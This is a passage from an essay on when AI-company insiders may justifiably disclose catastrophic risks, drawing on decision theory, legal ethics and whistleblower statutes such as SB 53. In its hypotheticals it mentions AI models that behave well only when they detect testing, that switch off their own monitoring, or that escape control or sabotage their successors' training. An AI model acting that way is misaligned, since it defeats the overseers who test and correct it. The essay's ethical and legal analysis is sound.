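People routinely take precautions against small risks. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which disputes the argument, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Nobody calls people fanatics for wearing a helmet or a seat belt. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) argues that efforts to prevent extinction "shelter within the herd of ordinary behaviors". He thinks it is difficult to find a principle that rules out such efforts without also ruling out seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

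The seat belt example is weaker than it looks. Someone who drives 500,000 miles over a lifetime has about a 0.1% chance of dying on the road, which is above all three cut-offs. Monton and Smith say that a person should judge similar choices together, so they can recommend wearing a seat belt on every trip. An insider may face a decision about disclosure only once. Wearing a seat belt also imposes almost no burden and breaks no promise.

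If a vaccine spares each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and 50 million people take it, it will almost certainly prevent roughly 500 deaths. These benefits add up across a population, as the deaths in Ford's memo do, but the benefits of many disclosures about AI would not.

Voting is much closer to the insider's situation, since many people contribute to a single result and each is very unlikely to change it. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* uses voting to defend work on causes with a small chance of a huge benefit. Suppose a vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 100 million people $100 better off. The expected benefit of voting is $1,000, which is plausibly worth half an hour in a queue. But few people would think it justified breaking a promise to drive a friend to hospital. The example shows that a tiny probability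 can give someone a reason to act, but not that the reason is strong enough to override an obligation. Voters also have a right to help decide the election, while an insider has agreed to keep quiet.

Kokotajlo's reactors may be the best comparison. An engineer who improves a valve might lower the chance of a meltdown by one in a million. She will probably never know whether it made a difference, yet nobody would liken paying for the improvement to accepting Pascal's wager. So a one-in-a-million chance can matter when the stakes are high and the mechanism is clear. None of these examples supports acting on far smaller probabilities, and Kokotajlo calls it "naive" to put preventing extinction first even at odds of one in a quadrillion.

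### A shared policy of disclosure

Kosonen's main reply to the No Difference Argument is that people who each ignore their own small effect can cause a disaster together. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Earth and 50,000 crews can each fire one rocket, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance of hitting it. If they all fire, there is a 92% chance that at least one will hit. But a crew that follows Buffon will ignore its own chance and save the fuel, and if every crew does this, the asteroid will hit the Earth.

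To avoid this, Kosonen says, people would have to consider what they can achieve as a group. She argues that if they should think this way, their combined chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is too large to ignore. Otherwise, ignoring small probabilities leads to disasters like the asteroid, so we should stop ignoring them. The argument is persuasive, although her conservative estimate that $1 billion for AI safety would lower the risk by at least 1 in 100,000 meets Condorcet's cut-off but not Buffon's.

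An insider could make a similar argument. If 1,000 people each make a disclosure that lowers the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by 0.1%, ten times Buffon's cut-off. She would then be judging a general policy of revealing skipped safety tests rather than her disclosure alone. If the policy were known, it could do more than the separate disclosures, since managers who expect staff to report a skipped test have a reason not to skip it. But managers might also stop telling staff which tests they skip.

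This argument has limits. Kosonen notes that if a huge number of people each gave the mugger their wallets, the chance that any of them would be rewarded would still be tiny, because every reward depends on whether he has magical powers. Insiders are somewhere between the mugger's victims and the rocket crews. Some of their uncertainty is specific to each case, such as whether a particular journalist will understand a document. But if no regulator has the power to stop a dangerous release, all 1,000 disclosures may fail for the same reason.

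Judging disclosures together as a policy can get a good one past a cut-off, but it doesn't improve the trade-off between lives saved and promises broken, either. A thousand disclosures save 1,000 times as many expected lives as one, but they also break 1,000 promises, so for someone who relies on expected harm, the benefit per broken promise is the same. Nor does a policy make bad disclosures good. If each has only a 45% chance of helping and a 55% chance of doing equal harm, a thousand of them raise the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000.

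Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, suggests another way to look past the single act, by treating each choice as part of a longer series. He argues that over such a series, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time. This is a good argument for someone who makes many gambles of similar size, such as a charity that funds hundreds of small projects. But one decision about extinction could easily outweigh everything else an insider ever does, so her other choices would do little to even out the result.

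The policy also has to be specific enough for others to follow. "Disclose whenever it might reduce the risk of extinction" would permit the payroll leak and the email scam, and thousands of employees would apply it very differently. "Tell a regulator if the company hides a failed safety test" covers fewer cases, but insiders who follow it are much more likely to help than to do harm. The appeal to a shared policy is therefore strongest for disclosures that most people in the same position would consider reasonable.

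### What both sides can accept

People who accept fanaticism and people who ignore tiny probabilities should agree on many cases. Neither has a good reason to dismiss a 1% chance of extinction, and both can support a disclosure with a large effect. Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and an insider's report has a 10% chance of getting a regulator to stop a release that would otherwise go ahead. Her report lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,000, which is well above every cut-off and saves 8.2 million lives in expectation.

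A fanatic and someone with a cut-off should both reject the payroll leak too, though for different reasons. Someone with a cut-off can say that the chance of preventing extinction is too small. A fanatic has to say that there is no evidence that the leak would help. Her position is less secure, because if the accountant found even slight evidence that it would, and future generations counted in full, the fanatic might have to accept the leak.

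The main disagreement is over disclosures that would lower the chance of extinction by about one in a million. A fanatic and Monton would both count this as 8,200 expected lives saved, while Buffon and Condorcet would count it as nothing unless they included the effects of other people's disclosures. An insider has no neutral way to choose between these views, and she probably couldn't tell one in a million from one in a billion. Her case for speaking will be stronger if it also rests on people's claim to know about a risk that someone is hiding from them, since that claim doesn't depend on the exact probability.

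She may also have a better argument if she points to smaller disasters, which experts think are much more likely than extinction. If an accident would kill 10,000 people and her disclosure lowered its chance by 1 in 1,000, the disclosure would save ten lives in expectation. This argument doesn't require multiplying a tiny probability by the world's population.

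## Imminence when the harm has no date

An accident that would kill 10,000 people has the same expected harm whether it would happen next week or in 2050, if the probability is the same. But most people would feel that an employee had a better excuse for breaking a promise if the accident were a week away. An AI insider's excuse may therefore seem weaker, because nobody can say when a catastrophe would happen, if it ever does.

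### Bok's demand for a present or imminent threat

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), the philosopher Sissela Bok gave the best-known argument for taking timing into account. She describes whistleblowing as a combination of dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation, which must concern a present or imminent threat. Past wrongs count only if they still affect what the organisation does. Risks in the far future don't count, because they lack the urgency that makes an alarm compelling and are not closely enough tied to particular people to justify accusing anyone.

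In her example of a rapid-transit system, an engineer can blow the whistle on safety defects that endanger passengers now or soon will. Revealing defects in a system that has closed would be of only historical interest, and revealing possible problems in one that is only partly designed and far from opening wouldn't be whistleblowing either. Read literally, this excludes much of what worries AI insiders, since the high estimates of extinction risk are mostly about systems nobody has built yet.

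Bok's condition is part of a definition of whistleblowing, though, so a warning that fails it could still be justified as something else. It is also unclear how soon the harm has to be. In the early 1970s three engineers at BART, the rapid-transit system then under construction around San Francisco, warned that its automatic train controls were unsafe. BART fired them in March 1972, six months before the first passengers boarded. In October a train failed to stop at the end of the line in Fremont and ran off the track, injuring several people. Bok's wording probably covers the engineers' final warnings, but they had started raising concerns well before that, when the controls would have been easier to change. If insiders have to wait until a system is nearly finished before they warn anyone, it will often be expensive to fix by then.

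### What imminence is for

Imminence seems to matter mainly because it tends to accompany three other things.

An imminent harm is usually more certain than a distant one. The further away a harm is, the more can happen to prevent it, so a forecast about tonight is usually better than a forecast about 2050. But there are exceptions. Astronomers can predict some asteroids' paths decades ahead, while a man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger creates an immediate danger with only a one-in-six chance of harm. With AI, waiting may not improve the forecast much. If a model behaves well in tests because it detects that it is being tested, an insider might learn little more about the danger until it is too late.

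Imminence can also indicate a lack of other remedies. William Black, a former US banking regulator, advises public employees to try official bodies such as inspectors general before going public "unless the threat to public safety was imminent", according to Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector*. The exception makes sense because official bodies are slow. But if no official body has the power to act, an employee may have no more options when a harm is ten years away than when it is ten days away. A distant harm may also need action now, as when a chemical is leaking slowly towards a reservoir.

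Imminence also helps identify a culprit. If a company plans to open an unsafe railway in 2040, most of the people who will decide whether to open it may not work there yet, so accusing today's managers of endangering passengers seems unfair. This was one of Bok's own reasons, and it is a good one when the important decisions have yet to be made, but it is weaker when someone has already made them and only the harm lies ahead. A manager who signs off on skipping a safety test is responsible for that today, whether disaster follows next month, in ten years or never.

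If these are the reasons imminence matters, an insider could try to establish each of them directly instead of asking how soon the harm will come. That would be more accurate but easier to abuse, because a date is harder to dispute than a worried employee's opinion about whether any other remedy is left.

### Self-defence and the last chance

Criminal lawyers have the same problem with self-defence, which traditionally requires an imminent attack. The legal scholar Paul Robinson imagines a kidnapper who says he will kill his prisoner in a week. The kidnapper brings food every morning, giving the prisoner a chance to kill him and escape. Under a strict imminence rule, the prisoner has to wait until the kidnapper comes to kill him, when resistance may be hopeless.

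In 1985 Judy Norman shot her husband while he slept, after he had beaten her for years and threatened to kill her. The Supreme Court of North Carolina ruled in 1989 that she could not claim self-defence because she faced no imminent threat. Many critics thought this ignored how little chance she would have had against him once he woke up. In 1993 the legal scholar Richard Rosen argued that imminence matters only because it usually shows that force is necessary, and that necessity should prevail when the two conflict. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code had moved some way in this direction in 1962, by requiring that force be "immediately necessary" instead of that the attack be imminent.

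This suggests a different test for insiders, based on the last chance to prevent a harm rather than on when the harm would occur. If a company is about to do something it can't undo, and the harm might follow in twenty years, the time to speak is before the company does it.

Kimberly Ferzan, another legal scholar, disagrees with Rosen. She argued in 2004 that imminence marks the point at which someone has become an aggressor, as well as indicating necessity. A person who has only made plans may still change his mind, and killing him for his plans punishes him for something he hasn't done. This is a serious objection to killing people early, but it has less force against disclosing early. An insider who tells a regulator about a plan to skip a test doesn't hurt anyone physically, and the managers remain free to change their minds and may even be more likely to. She is still accusing them of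 something, so she should make clear that they have only planned to skip the test.

The phrase "last chance" can't be taken quite literally either. Robinson's prisoner has seven mornings on which he could act, and only the seventh is the last. It would be absurd to make him wait until then if he might be weaker or the kidnapper might come early. But if the police were likely to find him by Wednesday, he ought to wait at least that long. The question is whether waiting would substantially reduce his chance of survival, and an insider can ask the same about the chance of preventing a catastrophe.

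### Lawyers and the poisoned water

Lawyers have strict duties of confidentiality, but the American Bar Association (ABA) has removed imminence from its model rule on when they may reveal a client's secret to prevent harm. Each US state can adopt or change the ABA's model rules of professional conduct. The old version of Rule 1.6, as Waste360 (2001) quotes it, let a lawyer reveal a secret to prevent a crime likely to cause "imminent death or substantial bodily harm". In August 2001 the ABA's delegates voted to drop the word "imminent". The current wording, which ANA's *Rule 1.6* (2024) reproduces, permits a lawyer to reveal what she reasonably believes necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm", whether or not the harm comes from a crime.

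FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers Competing Obligations* shows why the change mattered. In its example, a company called Nukem dumps plutonium and refuses to do anything about it. The plutonium will eventually reach the groundwater and kill people, but this may take years. Under the old rule, the company's lawyer had to keep quiet because the deaths were not imminent. Under the new one, she can disclose the dumping while there is still time to clean up the site.

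The official comment on Ohio's version of the rule, which OBLIC's *Rule 1.6* (2019) reproduces, says harm is "reasonably certain" if people will suffer it imminently, or if there is "a present and substantial threat" that someone will suffer it later unless the lawyer acts. The comment's example is a client who has discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The illness can come at any time, as long as the threat exists now. This is very close to the last-chance test. It also covers partial success, since the ABA's comment allows a disclosure that would only reduce the number of victims.

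Some states go further than the ABA's rule, which only permits a lawyer to report the poisoned water. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* notes that a lawyer there must report it. The opinion also lists factors for deciding whether a disclosure is necessary, including whether the consequences would be irreversible, whether the victims may be unaware of the threat, and how badly the disclosure would hurt the client. The first two would often favour disclosure by an AI insider.

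The lawyers' rule solves the problem of timing but not of probability. If thousands of people drink the water, harm to at least one of them can be "reasonably certain" even when each person's risk is small. A 1% chance of extinction would kill far more people in expectation, but nobody could call it reasonably certain. An insider could instead point to the phrase "substantial threat", which sounds less demanding. But the comment uses that phrase to explain what "reasonably certain" means, so reading it to cover a 1% chance would be a stretch.

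Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than plutonium is, because its harms are spread over decades. In *Disclosing the Danger*, Flatt proposes that many states' rules could permit or even require lawyers to reveal clients' activities related to greenhouse gas emissions. The proposal shows how much a rule can cover once it no longer requires harm to be imminent. Its weakness is that, although emissions as a whole will almost certainly kill people, stopping one client's emissions would barely change the total. AI has nearly the opposite problem, since a single company could conceivably cause the whole catastrophe but probably won't.

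A shorter version of the climate argument in Bloomberg Law adds that confidential information rarely hides a danger to many people. Where it could, as with a chemical spill, the law already clearly requires disclosure. Giving lawyers an exception without a time limit is therefore less alarming, because they will rarely need it. AI companies may be one of the few places where such situations come up regularly.

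### Therapists and the Tarasoff case

Therapists faced the same question earlier, over threats to individuals. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar briefly, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

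Tarasoff's parents sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who finds that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps, depending on the case. In August, the danger to Tarasoff was not imminent because she was on another continent, but it was a good time to prevent her death. The psychologist knew of the threat, and Poddar could not yet reach her. Poddar soon stopped coming to therapy, so waiting until she returned would have meant acting on much poorer information.

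The psychiatric profession objected that therapists can't reliably predict violence. The majority replied that therapists are legally required only to show the care and judgement that a reasonable therapist would, and that the psychologist in this case had predicted the killing. In dissent, Justice Clark argued that patients would stop confiding in therapists, so fewer dangerous people would get treatment and violence could increase. An AI company whose staff report their worries to outsiders could similarly start telling its staff less.

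California's court required the threat to have a more specific target. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender in custody had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if he were released. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a five-year-old boy within a day. Although the harm was imminent, the court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he hadn't threatened an identifiable child and a general warning to local parents would have done little good.

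This is less of a problem for AI insiders than it sounds, even though an AI catastrophe could harm everyone, because the court cared about whether the person who received a warning could use it. Parents could hardly have kept all their children indoors indefinitely, but a regulator who hears about a skipped safety test can demand that the company run it without knowing the victims' names.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a more flexible view in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A man awaiting sentence for an assault on a prostitute had told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer about a detailed plan to kidnap and kill other prostitutes in one district of Vancouver. The court considered how clear, serious and imminent the danger was, but said that a sufficiently clear and serious threat might not need a particular date. The man was on bail and had admitted breaking its conditions by visiting the district,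 which the majority took as evidence that the danger was imminent. The court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the plan, although the threat was to a group and not to a named person.

### Possible last chances in AI

AI development has several steps that could be last chances, though each is a last chance to prevent something different.

| Step | What becomes hard to undo | What an insider might know beforehand |
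|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Once the model exists, spies or criminals can steal it | The company's security is much weaker than it has told the government |
| Using a model internally | The model gets access to the company's code and computers | It failed a test of whether it obeys limits on its access |
| Using a model to build its successor | Hidden flaws may pass to the next model, in work that people can't fully check | The company has dropped its plan for checking the work |
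| Publishing a model for anyone to download | Nobody can recall the copies | Its safeguards against helping with biological weapons are easy to remove |

Publishing a model is the clearest case, because the company permanently loses control of it. Starting a training run is usually less final, since the company can stop the run or delete the result. But the start of a run could still be the last chance to prevent a theft or a danger that arises during training. A company that has spent heavily on a run will also be reluctant to delete the model.

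The middle two steps are the most troubling because outsiders may not know they have happened. The public notices a model's release, and the serious-harm test seems to fit that moment well because there is a product that can hurt people. But release may be too late to apply the test if the danger is that the model might escape human control or quietly sabotage the next model's training. In Bok's terms, an insider who spoke up before release would be revealing problems in a system far from implementation, even though the company had been running it every day.

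An insider also has to leave time for someone to respond. Suppose a company will start using a model to build its successor in twelve weeks, and a regulator would need eight weeks to investigate and intervene. She then has four weeks to gather evidence and try the company's own channels. If an appeal to the board takes ten weeks, she can't wait for the result before going to the regulator. On the last-chance test, she can reasonably use the channels she can complete in time and skip the rest. Without this exception, De George's requirement to exhaust the internal channels would let a company block any disclosure by answering slowly.

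How long she should wait depends on what she would learn. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that managers will run a missing safety test without pressure, and she will find out in a month. If they won't, reporting today has a 20% chance of making them run it, but reporting in a month has a 12% chance.

| | Chance that she breaks her promise | Chance that her report gets the test run |
|---|---|---|
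| Report today | 100% | 10% |
| Wait a month, then report if necessary | 50% | 6% |

Waiting halves the chance that she breaks her promise, but it also lowers the chance that the test gets run by four percentage points. Reporting today is therefore better only if getting the test run is worth more than 12.5 times the harm of breaking the promise. It probably isn't worth that much for a minor flaw, so she should wait. For a flaw that could kill thousands of people, it may well be, even though she would have another chance to report in a month. By this reasoning, when the stakes are high, people should speak before their last chance, often with less evidence than they would have later.

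### Treating every dispute as an emergency

The obvious objection is that any dispute could then count as an emergency, because people who feel strongly about a policy often believe that they must act now or lose their chance. An employee who thinks that AI is moving too fast could call every training run the last chance to save humanity and use that to justify any leak.

Governments have made the same mistake with far greater resources. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 argued for adapting the idea of an imminent threat to enemies who could strike without warning. The next year the United States invaded Iraq, largely because of weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Many of the war's supporters sincerely believed that waiting would be too dangerous. An imminence rule would have required evidence of a coming attack, and there was none.

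Protesters have made a similar argument in court, usually through the necessity defence, which excuses breaking the law to prevent a greater harm. *This Landmark Trial of Climate Activists* (Stephenson, 2018) describes how the Valve Turners used it in Minnesota after shutting down a tar-sands oil pipeline. The judge acquitted them on other grounds, so the jury never had to decide whether climate change was enough of an emergency. Wynd Kaufmyn, 69, was tried in San Francisco after she and others blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. According to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), she argued that the race to superhuman AI endangers humanity, but the jury wasn't persuaded that this fear justified breaking the law. She received 14 days in jail, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026).

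The usual reply is that the danger must be specific. Bok asks for this too, and distinguishes an alarm about a concrete risk from a gloomy prediction. An insider should be able to name the decision that creates the danger, say who will make it and explain how it could lead to harm. She should also have a fact that outsiders lack. "On Monday we will let a model write the training code for its successor, and we told the regulator it had passed a test that it failed" meets this test, while "We are building superintelligence too quickly" does not, even if it is true.

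If the test requires a specific danger, it leaves general disputes to people who can argue about them without disclosing confidential information. The overall danger of AI is already debated publicly. In November 2026, for example, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a court to freeze the development of the most advanced AI because of cyberattacks and catastrophic risks, as Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs*.

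Some professional codes set a much lower bar. *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* (2018) quotes a passage from the Association for Computing Machinery's code that obliges computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". Under the code, whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act. The passage doesn't require the harm to be imminent, but it warns that "capricious or misguided" reports can themselves be harmful. "Any signs" is a reasonable standard for telling a manager, but it is too low for going public because nearly every bug report in the industry would meet it.

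Specificity is not enough, since a fantasist can invent a date, a culprit and a mechanism. An insider also needs evidence for each step towards the predicted harm, and the step from a failed test to a catastrophe will usually have the least evidence.

A warning can also be right even if nothing happens. If insiders warned before each of ten releases, and each release carried a 1% risk of disaster, there would still be about a 90% chance that all ten passed safely. People would then remember the warnings as ten false alarms. An insider can protect her credibility by claiming less, for example that this is the last chance to test the model before the company relies on it. She may know that, but she almost certainly doesn't know that it is the last chance to prevent extinction.

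The last-chance test works worst when a danger builds up gradually. Suppose a company cuts its safety staff by 5% every three months. It could reverse any one cut, so none of them is a last chance, but after five years it would have only about a third of its original safety staff. An insider who waited for a decisive moment would never find one. She could instead treat the series of cuts as a single policy that creates the danger, and speak once she has good evidence that managers intend to continue it. But then she would be choosing the date herself, and someone who trusted the company more could reasonably choose a later one.

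## How whistleblower laws word the danger

An employee with good reason to speak may still want to know whether the law will protect her. Most whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who report certain dangers to certain recipients. Legislators therefore have to specify briefly how large, how likely and how near a danger must be, and their wording varies widely.

One example can show how much the wording matters. An evaluator who tests AI models for dangerous abilities reasonably believes there is a 1% chance that one of her company's models will escape human control and kill thousands of people within three years. If it killed 5,000, the expected harm would be 50 deaths. Her managers have read her results and plan to carry on. As far as she knows, the company has broken no law.

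Many whistleblower laws, including California's general one, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, cover only reports of illegal conduct. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* imagines a company whose tests show that its model can give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and breaks no rule, the California law does not protect an employee who tells the government. To protect that employee, a law has to cover reports of danger as well as reports of violations.

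### "Substantial and specific danger"

The usual American wording is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It comes from the law now called the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects federal employees who reasonably believe that what they disclose is evidence of such a danger.

The leading case on these words concerns Teresa Chambers, who was chief of the US Park Police. In December 2003 she told The Washington Post that her force was too small for its duties, and that a busy parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The Department of the Interior fired her. In 2008, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a federal appeals court named three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific: how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how bad the consequences would be. In 2010 the court applied these factors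 and held that Chambers had disclosed such a danger. She got her job back the next year.

The three factors are the probability, timing and size of the harm, but the court did not multiply them. In 2008 it treated probability and timing as signs of whether a danger is specific, and size as a sign of whether it is substantial. Since a danger has to be both, enormous harm might not make up for a small probability. In the same opinion, the court said there is no protection if harm could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions". A judge could still weigh the factors together, but that would be quite different from calculating expected deaths.

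The evaluator would do well on consequences and fairly well on timing, since three years is not the distant future. She would have more trouble with the 1% chance. Dam engineers would find that risk shockingly high, because it works out at about 1 in 300 a year, more than 3,000 times what the US Army Corps of Engineers tolerates for a dam failure that kills 1,000 people. But a judge who reads "improbable" in its ordinary sense could well apply it to a 1% chance. She would have a better case if she reported what she had seen, such as the model switching off its own monitoring in four tests out of fifty, because a known mechanism makes a danger less speculative than a percentage alone does.

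Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Chambers's parkway case is a good illustration. But it was about a fairly likely danger of ordinary size, so it doesn't show how a court would treat a huge but unlikely one. The Act protects only people who work for the federal government, so the evaluator could use it if she tested models for a federal agency but not if she worked for an AI company.

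### What each tribunal decided about Robert MacLean

Robert MacLean's case is the best-known example of someone disclosing a danger that never came about. He was a federal air marshal, one of the armed officers who travel on passenger flights to stop hijackers. In July 2003 the government warned the marshals of a possible hijacking plot. A few days later the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sent them a text message cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August, to save money on hotels. MacLean complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, but neither acted. He then told an MSNBC reporter. After the story came out and members of Congress protested, the TSA put the marshals back on the flights within 24 hours.

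The TSA later learned that MacLean was the source and fired him in 2006 for disclosing sensitive security information. The litigation lasted nine years. The Supreme Court decided a much narrower question than whether he was right to warn the public, although people often describe its ruling as a finding that he was.

| Tribunal | Year | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit | 2008 | The TSA could classify the text message as sensitive security information, even though it did so after firing him |
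| Merit Systems Protection Board | 2011 | The firing was lawful, because TSA regulations prohibited the disclosure |
| Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | 2013 | No statute specifically prohibited the disclosure, so the board had to consider whether it revealed a substantial and specific danger |
| Supreme Court | 2015 | By seven votes to two, a ban in a regulation does not remove an employee's protection |
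| Administrative judge of the board | 2015 | MacLean reasonably believed that he was disclosing a substantial and specific danger, so the law protected him |

Only an administrative judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled on the danger itself. That ruling came at the end of the case and depended on what MacLean could reasonably believe in July 2003. It didn't matter that no hijacking followed, and nobody had to estimate the chance of one numerically.

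The ruling helps the evaluator on both points, but her case differs from MacLean's. He revealed one decision, with dates, that left particular flights unguarded during a particular alert, and the TSA could reverse it in a day. The danger she reports is spread over three years and depends on what the model does. Her case would be closer to his if she reported a decision, such as a plan to give the model access to the company's servers next month despite her results.

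### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have extended the federal wording to private companies. Since January 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected workers who report an activity that they reasonably believe "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Before that, the danger had to come from an actual violation of the law. The section also covers former employees and individual contractors, which matters in AI because companies often hire outsiders to test their models. It protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, but not to the press. The RAISE Act, New York's law regulating AI developers, leaves these protections in place.

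New York's law sensibly uses imminence only to decide whether a worker must first try to tell her employer. She normally has to make a good-faith effort to do so before she goes to a public body, but she can skip this step if she reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious. A danger can therefore qualify even if no one can say when it will happen. The evaluator has already told her managers, so the rule would not delay her.

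Illinois requires only a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger, according to LawAI. That is easier to meet than New York's reasonable belief standard, because a sincere but careless mistake could qualify. Neither statute sets a minimum probability of harm. If judges in these states borrowed the factors from *Chambers*, the evaluator's 1% would raise the same doubt as in a federal case. Still, the wording of both statutes gives her an argument for protection that most states' laws don't.

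### California's SB 53

California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, wrote a separate rule for them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, protects certain employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer they work for is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

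- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition combines several uncertain terms, none of which has a numerical threshold. The employee must reasonably believe there is a danger resulting from a foreseeable and material risk. The evaluator should have little trouble showing that the risk is foreseeable, because she has foreseen the harm and has test results to support her.

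"Material" is harder, and the law doesn't define it. Securities law offers one possible guide. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible merger is material to investors depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. If a Californian court read SB 53 the same way, it would be using something close to expected harm, and a 1% chance of thousands of deaths would very plausibly be material. But the court might prefer a different reading, since SB 53 is meant to protect public safety rather than inform investors. The danger would also have to be "specific and substantial", which brings back the question from *Chambers*.

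SB 53 does not require the danger to arrive within a set time. The word "imminent" appears only in the company's duty to report incidents. The company must tell the authorities within 24 hours if it discovers an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and within 15 days for other incidents. So the evaluator's three years should not count against her, except perhaps as a sign that the danger is less specific.

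LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises most of the other limits, beginning with the threshold of more than 50 people. California's threshold is unusually high, since New York's law can apply when one person is at risk of significant harm. It is also difficult to apply. Someone who has found a flaw in a model can rarely tell whether it would kill 40 people or 60, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep employees quiet. The criticism is strong for moderate-sized accidents. It matters much less in the evaluator's case, because thousands of deaths are far above the threshold, and not at all for extinction.

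The single-incident rule could matter more. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. A model that escaped and shut down a city's water treatment would cause one incident, but if thousands of copies each caused a few deaths over a year, a court might count thousands of incidents. The evaluator can't know which would happen. She could reasonably argue that the escape itself is the incident, but the text does not settle this.

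One objection to the list of causes is that people die just as surely from causes it leaves out. In another LawAI example, a model gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The list doesn't cover this, however many people the bombs would kill, and it doesn't cover a cyberattack that a human directs. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends covering dangers from any cause. This seems right, because whistleblower laws exist partly so that the government learns of dangers it hasn't thought of. A list is more defensible in a law that makes companies prepare for particular disasters, since they need to know what to prepare for. The list does cover the evaluator's case, because it includes a model escaping control.

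Whether a whistleblower is protected may depend on who she works for. SB 53 protects the reporting of catastrophic risks only by an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That surely includes an evaluator on the company's own safety team. It may or may not include a security engineer, and it probably excludes an accountant who reads the test results by accident. This part of the law does not protect contractors or the staff of outside testing firms. An earlier draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers, though it set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is about right for outside evaluators but too strong for safety staff, who can now report a danger that breaks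 no law, which the general law never let them do.

The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague covered by the law who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists. LawAI doubts that the official recipients could do much, because California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. If LawAI is right, the evaluator could make a legal report that has almost no effect on the danger.

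If the company punishes her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. This helps her, because managers rarely write down that they are retaliating. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. That is negligible for a company with revenue above $500 million, the level at which the law's strictest duties begin.

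The evaluator may find it much easier to report a false statement by her company than to show that a 1% chance of disaster is a substantial danger, because the report wouldn't depend on probability. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If her company has announced that its tests found no sign that the model could escape, she can report a violation of the law, and so can any other employee, including the accountant, under the general whistleblower law. She would need reasonable cause to believe the statement was false, and her own test results would help to show that.

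### "Likely to be endangered" in Britain

The word "likely" in British whistleblowing law seems to defeat the evaluator's case. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a consultant had warned a client that its plan to cut jobs could break employment law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" requires more than a possibility or a risk, and that the breach had to be probable, or more probable than not.

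On that reading, a 1% chance of anything is not likely. But the evaluator can reasonably reply that the Act uses the word "endangered", not "harmed". *Kraus* was about a breach of a legal obligation, which either happens or doesn't, whereas a danger can exist even if no harm follows. If a factory removes the guard from a saw, its workers are in danger immediately, even if each has a 99% chance of keeping all his fingers. The evaluator can say that her company is already endangering people, in which case she doesn't need the word "likely".

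A court could also give "likely" a weaker meaning. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that in disability discrimination law the word means "could well happen". It would be hard to argue that a 1% chance meets even that standard.

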